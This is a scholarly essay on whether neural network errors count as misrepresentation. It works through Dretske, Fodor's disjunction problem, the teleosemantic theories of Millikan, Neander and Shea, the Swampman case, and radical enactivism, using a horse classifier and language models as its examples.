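# Misrepresentation, hallucination and error as tests of content in neural networks

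## What content is and why the capacity for error is thought to show it

In the philosophy of mind, misrepresentation occurs when a state represents things as being one way when they are another. A false belief is the standard example. Many philosophers hold that a state has content, meaning that it represents anything at all, only if it could misrepresent. This condition comes from debates about human and animal minds. Neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, also make mistakes, and people who work with them often describe these mistakes in terms of belief, saying for example that a network "thinks" there is a horse in the picture. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true.

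Suppose an image classifier, a network that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list, is given a photograph of a cow in a field at night and outputs "horse". Something has gone wrong, but the label alone doesn't show what. Perhaps some state inside the network represents a horse as being there, and that representation is false. Or perhaps the network has merely failed to do what its builders wanted, like a jammed toaster, and nothing in it is false because nothing in it represents anything. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* uses a cow at night to explain this problem to researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

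### Content, correctness and malfunction

The content of a state is how it represents something as being. A state with content has a correctness condition, which is how things must be for the state to be true or accurate. For a sentence or a belief, philosophers call this the truth condition. In an example from Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), Tom is Swiss and somebody writes "Tom is Armenian". The sentence would be true if Tom were Armenian, and it keeps that truth condition even though he is Swiss. A state misrepresents when it has a correctness condition that the world does not meet.

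A part malfunctions when it fails to perform its function, meaning what it is supposed to do, as a heart is supposed to pump blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin but cannot secrete any because of internal damage. The gland fails by the standard its function sets, but the failure involves no falsehood, because secretions are neither true nor false. The question is whether the network's mistake about the cow is like the gland's failure or like the sentence about Tom.

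A neural network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for a given input, called the activation. Training adjusts the network to improve some quantity, called the training objective. For the cow classifier, the objective is agreement with the labels people have attached to photographs. For a large language model, it is, at least at first, next-word prediction, which means assigning high probability to the word that actually follows a given stretch of text.

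Researchers have two main ways to find out what an activation has to do with a given subject, such as horses. They can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and predicts some property of the input. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that when a probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the property. They can also make an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the information can be recovered from the activations, so researchers need an intervention to find out whether the rest of the network depends on it.

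Engineers call almost any activation a "representation", meaning only that it encodes the input internally. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this usage works in engineering but misleads people when they move from it, without further argument, to claims about what a model represents in the philosopher's sense. In that sense, it is a substantive question whether the activation that correlates with horses is about horses.

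### Information that cannot be false

The capacity for error is thought to be a mark of content because it distinguishes thoughts from things that merely carry information. Smoke carries information about fire, but if a stage machine fills a wood with smoke and a walker calls the fire brigade, the mistake is the walker's, not the smoke's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the contrast with measles. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she does have measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether she is ill or well. Thoughts, like the sentence, keep their meaning when they are false, and a theory that models them on smoke or spots has to explain how this is possible.

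Fred Dretske tried to build the whole account from the smoke end. In his theory, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises, a signal r carries the information that s is F when the following holds, with k standing for what the receiver already knows:

> P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

On Dretske's account, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. He has three reasons for requiring certainty rather than high probability. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both, because the joint probability may fall below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain in which every link meets the threshold, since two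 links of 0.91 can leave less than 0.9 from end to end. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and it would be odd to say they have the information that it is.

Requiring certainty makes information factive: a state carries the information that p only if p is true. On this account, false information is not a kind of information. But beliefs are sometimes false, and Dretske grants that if beliefs are internal representations, they "must be capable of misrepresenting how things stand". Having content must therefore involve more than carrying information, and the theory needs to explain how a state can keep the content that p when p is false.

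One could give up the demand for certainty. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a belief has p as its content precisely when the belief and p are positively correlated, then misrepresentation is obviously possible, since a positive correlation can have exceptions. The measures that people apply to networks also allow exceptions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains when Y is already known. Mutual information is above zero whenever the two variables are not independent, even if neither comes close to guaranteeing the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise notes that Dretske's notion of information would rule out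 misrepresentation if representing were simply carrying information, and that other notions of information might not.

False information is impossible under one strict definition of information, and that result is a weak basis for conclusions about neural networks. The lasting problem is a different one, which looser definitions do not solve by themselves.

### The disjunction problem

Fodor's 1984 paper gave the difficulty its best-known form. Boghossian illustrates it in *Naturalizing Content* with a horse and a cow that looks like a horse. It is a problem for the simplest causal theory, on which an inner state means whatever property causes it as a matter of law. Here the inner state, H, is a state of the classifier.

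1. Horses cause H. The natural suggestion is that H means "horse".
2. One night a cow causes H. This looks like an error: H says "horse", and there is no horse.
3. The cow's effect was no miracle, however. Cows seen in that light and from that angle are enough to bring H about.
4. According to the theory, anything that is enough to bring H about falls under what H means. So H means "horse or cow at night".
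5. The thing in the field is a cow at night. So H is true, and the error has disappeared.

The same move can explain away any error. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, observes that misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". Saying that H means whatever it correlates with best doesn't help either. As Fodor notes, H correlates better with horses-or-cows-at-night than with horses, because the disjunction includes the cases that looked like exceptions.

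An interpretability researcher might look for an activation that is high if and only if there is a horse in the picture. This search may miss a state that means "horse", because the state will sometimes be high for cows. It will then look like a state with two meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes this point, and correlations cannot show which description is right. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Use and usability*, using the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but measuring the information in its inner states would not reveal the error, because those states depend on the scene just as much as they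 did before.

It is hard to exclude the route from the cow to H as unreliable, because the route is perfectly reliable if one describes the circumstances in enough detail (this distance, this darkness, this cow). Some errors are also systematic. *Covariance II* imagines a person who always mistakes shrews for mice. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises the more sweeping possibility that nothing is coloured, in which case our colour experiences get the world wrong in the same way every time. Theories that tie content to what a state tracks have difficulty allowing for that. A classifier that calls every cow at night a horse would be a more ordinary example of systematic error.

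Dretske proposed instead that learning fixes a state's content. While a child is learning the concept of a bird, a teacher's examples and corrections tie an inner state to birds, so the state comes to represent birds. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the state still has that content and is false. The proposal suits neural networks well. Fodor objected that human life has no principled moment at which learning ends and use begins, but many networks do have such a moment, when their builders stop training and release them.

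Fodor's main objection does not depend on that moment, though. Had a cow at night turned up during training, it would have caused H then too. If we count what would have happened as well as what did, training tied H to "horse or cow at night" all along. The obvious reply is that the teacher would have corrected the mistake. Fodor thinks this reply concedes the point, because it makes the content of H depend on what the teacher intended, and intentions already have content. A classifier would be corrected through a label, which records what a human annotator took the picture to show. Fodor's argument leaves open whether correction can fix a network's content without taking that content from the annotator.

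Fodor's later solution was to ask which causal link depends on the other. Cows at night cause H only because horses do, but horses would still cause H if cows stopped. So H means "horse". *Covariance II* doubts the asymmetry. Cows cause H by looking horsey, and that link can break because horsey looks stop causing H, but then horses stop causing it too. To get the answer Fodor wants, one has to break the cow link in one way and the horse link in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution of this general kind has been commonly accepted. The most influential reply in recent work on networks is that a state's content comes from its function, meaning what it is supposed to indicate.

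A commenter on the interpretability dialogue suggests looking at what the system goes on to expect, instead of at functions. On this view, if H leads the system to predict a brown coat and a mane when someone switches on a torch, and the torch shows a cow, then the system was objectively wrong. The suggestion has some merit, though it suits a network that cleans up grainy pictures and turns the dark cow into a crisp horse better than it suits a classifier that only outputs a label. But it leaves open what gives a state its content, because a prediction must already have content before it can be false.

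The disjunction problem is also a little broader than the problem of error. A thought about cows can cause a thought about horses without anyone making a mistake. Treating the two problems as one ["may be too quick"](#), according to the notes to the encyclopedia's article.

The caution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* matters for language models because the word "saddle" might well raise an activation associated with horses without this being an error.

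### The misrepresentation requirement

The misrepresentation requirement is the thesis that a state has content only if it could misrepresent. The usual argument is that a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true when the day is sunny and false when it is not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If no weather could make the state false, it would not distinguish sunny days from others, and we would have no reason to say it was about sunshine.

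Jacqueline Harding has adapted the requirement to networks. In her version, which Yetman quotes, it should be possible "at least in principle" for an activation to misrepresent a property of an input. Because the requirement is only that error be possible, a classifier that has labelled every photograph correctly so far may still satisfy it.

A wrong label does not by itself show that a network can misrepresent. Suppose a network labels a cow "horse". To call this a misrepresentation, we must already have reason to think that some state of the network has the correctness condition that a horse is there, which is the point at issue. Collecting more mistakes does not solve this problem. We need an independent reason for assigning one correctness condition rather than another, and one way to look for it is to correct the suspect activation and see whether the output becomes correct.

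Not everyone accepts that representation requires a capacity for error. Yetman offers four other conditions as together sufficient: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies with the example of a map of Toronto. A traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will quite reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is correct only about the highways will do fine by keeping to them.

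The examples show that one cannot infer accuracy directly from performance, but they are weaker evidence against the requirement itself. The driver's map is mostly inaccurate, and it could not be inaccurate unless the streets had to be a certain way for it to be right. Yetman also mentions knowledge, which represents but cannot be false, since nobody can know something untrue. It seems enough to reply that the requirement concerns the kind of state. When a person knows it is sunny, her belief is the kind of state she could also have had on a day when she was wrong.

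### False outputs and false internal states

These disputes often involve three kinds of network error. The first is hallucination, in which a language model fluently states something false or unsupported. The second is the misclassification of an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. The third is an error in a world model, a set of internal states that tracks a situation, such as a board position or a street map, and guides the output.

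It matters whether we are talking about a model's output or its internal states. If a language model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the sentence is false given what it means in English, and it would be just as false if a machine had assembled it by rolling dice. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares such a model to Wikipedia, which misrepresents only by way of its readers, and adds that the model may be doing well by the standard of predicting the next word. An activation has no community of readers to give it a meaning, so if it is false, something other than English must have given it a correctness condition.

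A model's internal state and its output can also differ in accuracy. A model could have an internal state that is right about Australia's capital and still write "Sydney" because a user has asked it to play a character who is bad at geography. A wrong internal state can also produce a correct output, just as a driver with a bad map can still arrive on time. Inferring a false internal state from a false sentence, or an accurate one from a run of true sentences, therefore requires further argument.

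Philosophers disagree about whether a neural network's errors can be misrepresentations and, if they can, why. Some hold that they can be misrepresentations in the full sense, because training gives internal states functions. On this view, a state with the function of indicating horses is false when it occurs and there is no horse. Radical enactivists, who follow Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, think that a system can be directed at a thing and miss it without having described it truly or falsely. If this view is applied to networks, their errors are failures without truth conditions. Others accept that the errors involve falsehood or inaccuracy, but only relative to the network's training text or to a person who interprets its output.

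## The view that network errors are misrepresentations because trained states have functions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, while the noise did nothing for them. That difference is the usual reason for calling pumping the heart's function and the noise a by-product. It also explains how a heart can fail, since a stopped heart still belongs to a line of hearts that exist because they pumped. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that try to use functions of this sort to explain how states can be true or false.

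The argument runs as follows.

1. Some process keeps a part of a system, or makes more parts like it, because of an effect that the part has.
2. That effect is the part's function.
3. Some inner states have the function of corresponding to a condition in the world. They did useful work in the past because the condition held when they occurred. The condition is then the state's correctness condition.
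4. When the state occurs and the condition does not hold, the state is false.

None of this requires anyone to interpret the state. That matters because, as Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics*, if a state gets its meaning only from another state that interprets it, the interpreting state's meaning must also be explained, and a regress begins. The argument depends mostly on step 3. The pineal gland, for example, has a function but does not reach that step. Defenders of teleosemantics largely agree that parts have functions but disagree about when a part's function is to correspond to something, and to what.

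### Dretske's bacteria

Fred Dretske offered an answer in "Misrepresentation" (1986). He kept his demand for certainty as a requirement on what he now called indicating, but added that something can have the function of indicating a condition and fail to do it. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ring carries no information about a visitor. As Feser (2010) explains Dretske's idea, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. But people gave the doorbell its function, and Dretske wanted an example of a function that nobody had assigned.

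Dretske looked for "nature's way of making a mistake" in ocean bacteria that need water without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into sediment where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. This looks like a mistake, but whether it is one depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating, a difficulty that Dretske saw and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, they have misrepresented, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, there is no error, because the bar magnet really has changed the field. The bacteria find the sediment only by way of the field, so evolution could not favour indicating one without the other. An extra sense, such as the ability to detect light, would not help, because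 the bacteria's inner state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske appealed to learning to solve this problem. If a creature can learn any number of new cues to the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues for its state to indicate, and what the cues have in common is the thing itself. At first he required this capacity for all determinate content. That seems too strong, since it would rule out errors in innate perception, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. Oddly, a classifier in training could meet the requirement, since it can keep acquiring new cues to horses, such as hooves or the outline of a rider, but a released classifier usually could not, because its weights (the adjustable numbers that connect its layers) no longer change.

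### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan focuses more on how a signal is used. In her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, a system that responds to it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. In the past, diving helped them when there was danger at that place and time, and otherwise it wasted energy. So the splash represents danger there and then, and a splash prompted by a harmless drifting log is false.

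In general, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way it did on the occasions that explain why such consumers exist. Those occasions need not be typical. A beaver's splash could be a false alarm nine times out of ten and still mean danger, if beavers that dive have survived because of the tenth. This account therefore drops Dretske's requirement of certainty. It also seems to avoid his problem with the bacteria, because the lack of oxygen, not the magnetic field, kept them alive.

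Millikan also requires the signals to form a system. If the time or place of the splash changes, so do the time and place of the danger it represents. The waggle dance of honeybees is a richer example, since the length and direction of the dancer's run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. An activation could belong to such a system, since it is a list of numbers that varies from input to input. Radical enactivists accept that signals have functions but deny that this makes them true or false. Millikan's defenders can reply that a signal already has a correctness condition if its consumer depends on it matching the world.

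### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. *A Tale of Two Froggies* (2001) notes that some frogs will swallow many things other than flies if the things move across their visual field at the right speed and distance. Suppose somebody flicks a lead pellet past a healthy frog, and the frog snaps at it.

On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual system is the producer, and the machinery that throws out the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means that there is frog food at that spot, and when a pellet flies past, the signal is false. Yet the frog's eyes, brain and tongue are working just as they did in its ancestors. The feeding system malfunctions in the thin sense that it doesn't deliver food as it is supposed to, but it fails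 because the target is a pellet, not because any part of the frog is broken.

The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* calls misrepresentation a kind of malfunctioning. Unless "malfunctioning" is meant in the thin sense, this could mislead researchers into looking for a broken part. Toribio separates misrepresentation from malfunctioning, using "mindless misrepresentation" for one kind of error in a system that is not malfunctioning. The distinction matters for networks because a network can do all its arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer.

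The example depends on what the frog's signal means, and Karen Neander disagrees with Millikan about that. Neander's 1995 paper "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" discusses how error relates to breakdown. On the theory she developed later, a perceptual system has the function of producing particular states in response to particular things, and each state represents what it is supposed to be a response to. Evolution can have favoured only sensitivities that frogs actually had, and frogs' eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. So the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and it is true when the frog snaps at the pellet. On this view, a frog with a damaged thalamus does misrepresent when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, but that error comes from a malfunction. Neander's theory still seems to allow false states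 in a healthy system. A grey patch may look reddish to a person with normal eyes because of the surrounding colours, and the state that represents red is then false.

Jerry Fodor used the frog to object to teleosemantics in general. Suppose that in the frog's pond, all and only flies are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it looks arbitrary to say that the function is to detect flies. The choice affects what counts as an error. When the pellet goes by, the signal is false if it means "fly" or "frog food" and true if it means "small, dark, moving thing". When a small edible beetle goes by, the signal is false only if it means "fly".

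The problem remains even without perfect overlap, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes increased their oxygen uptake. This let them climb higher to better summer pasture, which improved their health and so their chances of reproducing. Every link in the chain helps explain why the change spread. Similarly, the frog's signal is linked to both small dark things and food, and both links help explain why the mechanism exists.

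Millikan and Neander each have a principled way of choosing a link, but each has a drawback. If the consumer's success fixes the content, as Millikan holds, it is hard to explain why the content is just "frog food" and not something more specific, because an infected fly does not help a frog either, and neither does a fly with a crow standing next to it. Millikan answers that the producer would need the function of making signals that match such a specific condition, and that it has no access to anything that carries that information. Paul Pietroski objects with an example about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives the kimu an inner state that red things cause, and they like being in that state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state represents the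 absence of snorf, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would follow a red flag into a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state represents red, but it also implies that a healthy frog makes no mistake about the pellet.

Some philosophers think the frog's signal has no fully determinate content. Bergman (2021), whom the encyclopedia cites, compares this to vagueness. That position seems reasonable, and it still allows a state to be definitely in error in some cases, even if nothing settles whether it is in error in others. For example, when the injured frog lunges at a large hand, there is no fly, frog food or small dark thing in front of it, so its signal is false on every candidate content.

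### Shea's task functions

Natural selection did not build networks such as image classifiers, so any functions they have of their own must come from another source. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the most developed account of how learning could supply them. Shea begins with the outputs of a whole system and counts an output as a task function if it meets two conditions.

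- It is robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised it, or else someone has designed the system to produce it.

The list of stabilising processes is deliberately short. Larry Wright proposed that F is a function of a thing if the thing is there because it does F. A small rock on a river bed meets that condition if it stays in place because it holds up a larger rock, but few people would say the small rock has a function.

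Learning can give an output a function that evolution did not. A child who learns to clap because a parent smiles has acquired an output with the function of making the parent smile. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain has also acquired a task function, although the habit does it no good. The rat example helps with networks, because it is hard to see what could be good for a classifier. It also partly answers a commenter on the interpretability dialogue, who objects that a perception can be mistaken about stars and comets, which make no difference to anyone's survival.

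Inner states then get their content from how they help the system perform its task. Shea requires only that a state correlate with some condition, so that the condition's probability given the state differs from its probability otherwise, and that this correlation explain how the system performs the task. His example is a machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. One register, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, holds the position of the power source. The machine computes δ = t − r, sets its speed according to δ, and stops when δ is zero.

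Suppose the power source is at 10 and the machine starts at 4. Then r is 4 and δ is 6, and the machine moves until r is 10. If noise makes r two units too high, r reaches 10 when the machine is at 8, so the machine stops short and does not recharge. Only the first run succeeds, because r represents the machine's position correctly there and misrepresents it in the second. Shea thinks the purpose of talking about content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. In a reply to critics, Shea adds the case of delusion, where people's lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world.

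If t is also two units too high, the errors cancel and the machine arrives. This exception does not refute the claim, because the claim is about what explains success and failure.

### A horse feature in training

Suppose that one number in a classifier's activation, h, is high when a picture contains certain horse-like shapes. A weight, w, connects h to the output "horse". Let p be the probability that the network gives to "horse", and let y be 1 if the annotator's label for the picture is "horse" and 0 if it is not. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, works out for each weight which way a small change would reduce the error on the current examples, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. With the standard measure of error for classifiers,

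> change in w = η × (y − p) × h,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose η is 0.1. The network is shown a horse, h is 2, and p is 0.3. The weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2, or 0.14. Next comes a cow in shadow that also makes h equal to 2, and p is 0.6. The weight goes down by 0.12. A picture of a teapot leaves h at zero, so the weight doesn't change. The same error also adjusts the earlier weights that produce h. After many steps, h strongly influences "horse" because it was high when the pictures contained horses, though the cows it responded to reduced that influence.

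This fits the four steps quite closely. Training kept the connection because it raised the probability of "horse" for pictures of horses, and it did so because h correlated with horses. So the presence of a horse is the condition h is supposed to correspond to. If the released network is given a picture of a cow at night and h is high, h is false. The earlier layers resemble Millikan's producer and the later layers her consumer, and training has adjusted them to each other. No engineer needs to have designed h or even know that it exists.

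The falsity of h also helps explain the classifier's error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost carries out an algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same. According to the paper, it is natural to call this misrepresentation and to use it to explain the network's wrong label. Likewise, the classifier calls the cow a horse because h represents a horse as present.

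Fodor objected to Dretske that a cow at night would also have caused the state during training. That is true, but defenders of the functional account can appeal to the weight's history. On their account, only the firings that explain why the connection survived matter, and a cow labelled "cow" would have weakened the connection. The update also doesn't need to draw on the annotator's understanding, because y is just a number in the equation and the weight would have changed in the same way if a coin toss had produced that number.

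The function of h may still depend on the annotators, however. If they had mistaken cows at night for horses, those cows would have strengthened the connection, so it is unclear whether h's function is to correspond to horses or to whatever annotators call horses. A third candidate is a horse-like outline, which is all that the earlier layers can detect. A theory like Millikan's favours "horse", or perhaps "what annotators call a horse", and makes h false when the cow appears. A theory like Neander's favours the outline and makes h true, as long as the cow has that outline. Whether the classifier's best-known kind of mistake is a misrepresentation therefore depends on the same dispute that arises for frogs, which nobody has settled. Adversarial images make the choice harder still. However, if h is high for a blank wall, it is false on all three candidates.

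Mendelovici's objection from systematic error still has some force here. If every picture labelled "horse" had shown a donkey, training would have tied h to donkeys, and on this account h could not have been wrong about them all along. The account can allow for systematic errors about cases absent from training.

### Whether gradient descent is enough like selection

Evolution works on populations, where useful traits spread because animals that have them tend to leave more offspring. Gradient descent changes a single network, so nothing reproduces and no rival networks die out.

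Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation needs neither a population nor reproduction. A system only has to vary, have some states that last longer than others, and produce new states that resemble the previous ones in how long they tend to last. His example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters and one correct sequence. At one guess a second, spinning all the wheels at random would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the sequence. If each correct letter stays fixed once it comes up, the search takes about ten minutes and uses only one lock. Arthur thinks gradient descent works the same way. A network's weights change a lot when its errors are large and hardly at all when they are small, so good settings persist.

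Arthur considers an obvious disanalogy between evolution and training. Mutations are random with respect to what an animal needs, while gradient descent computes the direction of change. He replies that breeders also bias variation, and we still count that as selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random weights with which training begins. A new network contains many accidental patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. This is a fair picture of competition inside one network, though it is only an analogy.

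Even if Arthur is right, he has shown only that a whole set of weights can adapt, whereas teleosemantics needs particular states to have functions. A second worry is that gradient descent changes a weight because the change would help, while a function depends on what did help. The equation for w partly answers both worries. The change is proportional to h, so the weight moves only when h has fired, and it increases when a horse was there. The feature's past firings are therefore among the causes of its present influence. The comparison with evolution is also less pressing on Shea's account, which treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. Not every activation will have a function. An activation may correlate closely with horses but have survived only because training never disturbed it, in which case it has no function, like the noise the heart makes.

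### Pre-training and later tuning

An image classifier may have a single training objective throughout, but most chatbots have had at least two. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's ideas to them and concludes that different stages of training give a model different tasks. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word. In a common form of later tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores are used to adjust the model.

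The paper's example is a model that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it for a while, "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model whose task is to continue text as people would, but a failure for one whose task is to name the capital. Pre-training does not correct a false continuation that is also the likely one. In later tuning, raters may mark an answer down because it is false, in which case its falsity helps shape the model. But raters can only mark down what they take to be false, so their feedback will stabilise any mistake they share.

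These tasks belong to the whole model and do not settle what an inner state represents. A model whose only task is prediction could still track the real capitals as a step towards predicting text, though *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), among other works, examines whether a language model's functions concern the world at all.

Later tuning also starts from the pre-trained weights, so a state may have arisen under one objective and survived under another. A penguin's flippers similarly descend from wings, but nobody thinks their function is still flight. Some philosophers therefore hold that recent selection fixes a part's function. On this view, a language model's state that first arose to predict "Warsaw" could acquire the function of corresponding to Poland's capital if later tuning kept it because the answers it produced were true. If the tuning never involved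 geography, it is hard to see how the state's function could have changed.

### A network with no history

Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks as Davidson would and convinces Davidson's friends that he is Davidson. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on the standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no functions and no content. Many people find it hard to accept that, on these theories, he has no beliefs and so no false ones.

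Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights as the trained classifier. The two networks would give the same label to every picture, and both would label the cow at night a horse. On this view, h is false in the trained network but neither true nor false in the accidental one, because the accidental network's weights don't result from training. In an ordinary copy of the trained network, h is still false, because the copy's weights do result from that training.

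Millikan and Neander hold that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. Before chemists knew what water was, people could imagine water without hydrogen, but they were wrong to think it possible. Similarly, a state's history may turn out to be what makes it a belief. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman is not a counterexample.

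Shea accepts the verdict for the moment of creation but denies that it lasts. He imagines two swamp macaques, one of which reaches for grapes while the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is right or wrong in any real sense. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and helped to preserve its habit, while reaching to the side has done nothing for the second, so the first monkey can now make mistakes. Landau and Keren take this to suggest that language models need not have evolved in order to represent.

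That seems right for trained networks, but it helps less with the accidental classifier. A monkey keeps learning, whereas the classifier's weights are fixed, so it will learn nothing from its mistakes. Shea also allows functions to come from contributing to survival, but only in organisms. If somebody found the file and used it to sort photographs, the classifier might have a function derived from its user, as a doorbell does, but it would need training to have a function of its own.

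Bence Nanay's proposal could avoid the problem by defining a trait's function as what would contribute to fitness, regardless of the trait's history. For a network, the counterpart would be what would reduce its errors. Shea objects that far too many effects would be useful in some circumstances. The objection applies with some force to the classifier, since h would reduce errors on one set of pictures and increase them on another, and only its history determines which set is relevant. But if function depends on history, no examination of the finished network could distinguish the trained file from the accidental one. A researcher who wants to know whether h is false when the cow appears would have to find out how h came to be there.

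## The radical enactivist view that a state can fail without being false

A philosopher could accept nearly all of the functional account of the horse classifier and still deny that any of the classifier's states is ever false. Training gave the number h a function, and h performs it badly when a cow at night makes it high. On the functional account, the presence of a horse is also h's correctness condition, so h is false in this case. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the move from function to correctness condition in the case of animals. They think selection and learning give rise to standards of success and failure, but that truth and accuracy require something more.

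Radical enactivism belongs to a group of theories that explain cognition through an organism's interactions with its surroundings. Steiner (2019), in *Content, Mental Representation and Intentionality*, notes that some of these theories still allow internal representations for more complex tasks. Radical enactivists deny that anything in the brain has content by nature. They accept that sentences have content but think it comes from linguistic practices.

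### Directed at something without describing it

A dog that jumps for a ball and misses has failed, but it has not made a false statement about where the ball was. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, think that all basic cognition is like this. An animal can be directed at a thing, and succeed or fail with it, without describing it truly or falsely. They call this contentless targeting Ur-intentionality.

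Radical enactivists regard teleosemantics as the most promising naturalistic theory of how minds are directed at things, and keep most of it. On their view, a history of selection explains what an animal's response targets, and correspondences between the animal's states and its environment explain why the response succeeds other than by luck. They drop only the claim that these correspondences are truth conditions, and call the result "teleosemiotics". They deny that this theory reduces animals to stimulus-response machines, since a living thing can adapt its behaviour flexibly without representing anything.

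On the radical enactivist view, content begins with public language. People who have learned to make claims, and to hold one another to them, can say and think things that are true or false. A radical enactivist can therefore agree that the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. The dispute is about states whose meaning doesn't come from such practices, and the functional account describes h as one of these.

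### The case against content in basic minds

The argument has four premises.

1. Covariation is not content. If one thing varies reliably with another, it is evidence about the other, but it makes no claim that could be false.
2. Giving a covarying state a function adds a standard of success. It does not add a correctness condition.
3. Selection cannot settle under which description an animal represents a thing, for example as a fly or as food.
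4. Explanations of what the animal does lose nothing if they leave content out.

Hutto and Myin conclude that basic cognition has no content. Most defenders of teleosemantics accept the first premise, which is why they introduced functions, but they deny the second.

"Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy," Hutto and Myin write. They give more detail in an earlier book, which Mann and Pain (2021) quote at length in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. A state may be reliably caused by some feature of the world, reliably bring about some response, and exist because its predecessors did both, without necessarily having the function of representing that things are a certain way. Its function may be only to guide the response. As a rough comparison, a key opens a door because it was cut to match the lock. A badly cut key won't open the door, but nobody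 would call it false.

Defenders of teleosemantics can answer that a key stays the same whatever happens around it, while a beaver's splash varies with the time and place of the danger. This difference is real, but Hutto and Myin can ask why variation should turn a match into a truth condition, and the answer is not obvious.

The third premise concerns Fodor's worry about the frog. Fodor concluded that teleosemantics gives the wrong account of content, but Hutto and Myin suspect there is no content to account for. They cite a suggestion by Goode and Griffiths that the rival descriptions complement one another, so that the frog's signal would mean something like "small, dark and moving, nutritious, fitness enhancing, fly". A theory of targeting doesn't need such a list, because the fly that the tongue hits fits all of these descriptions.

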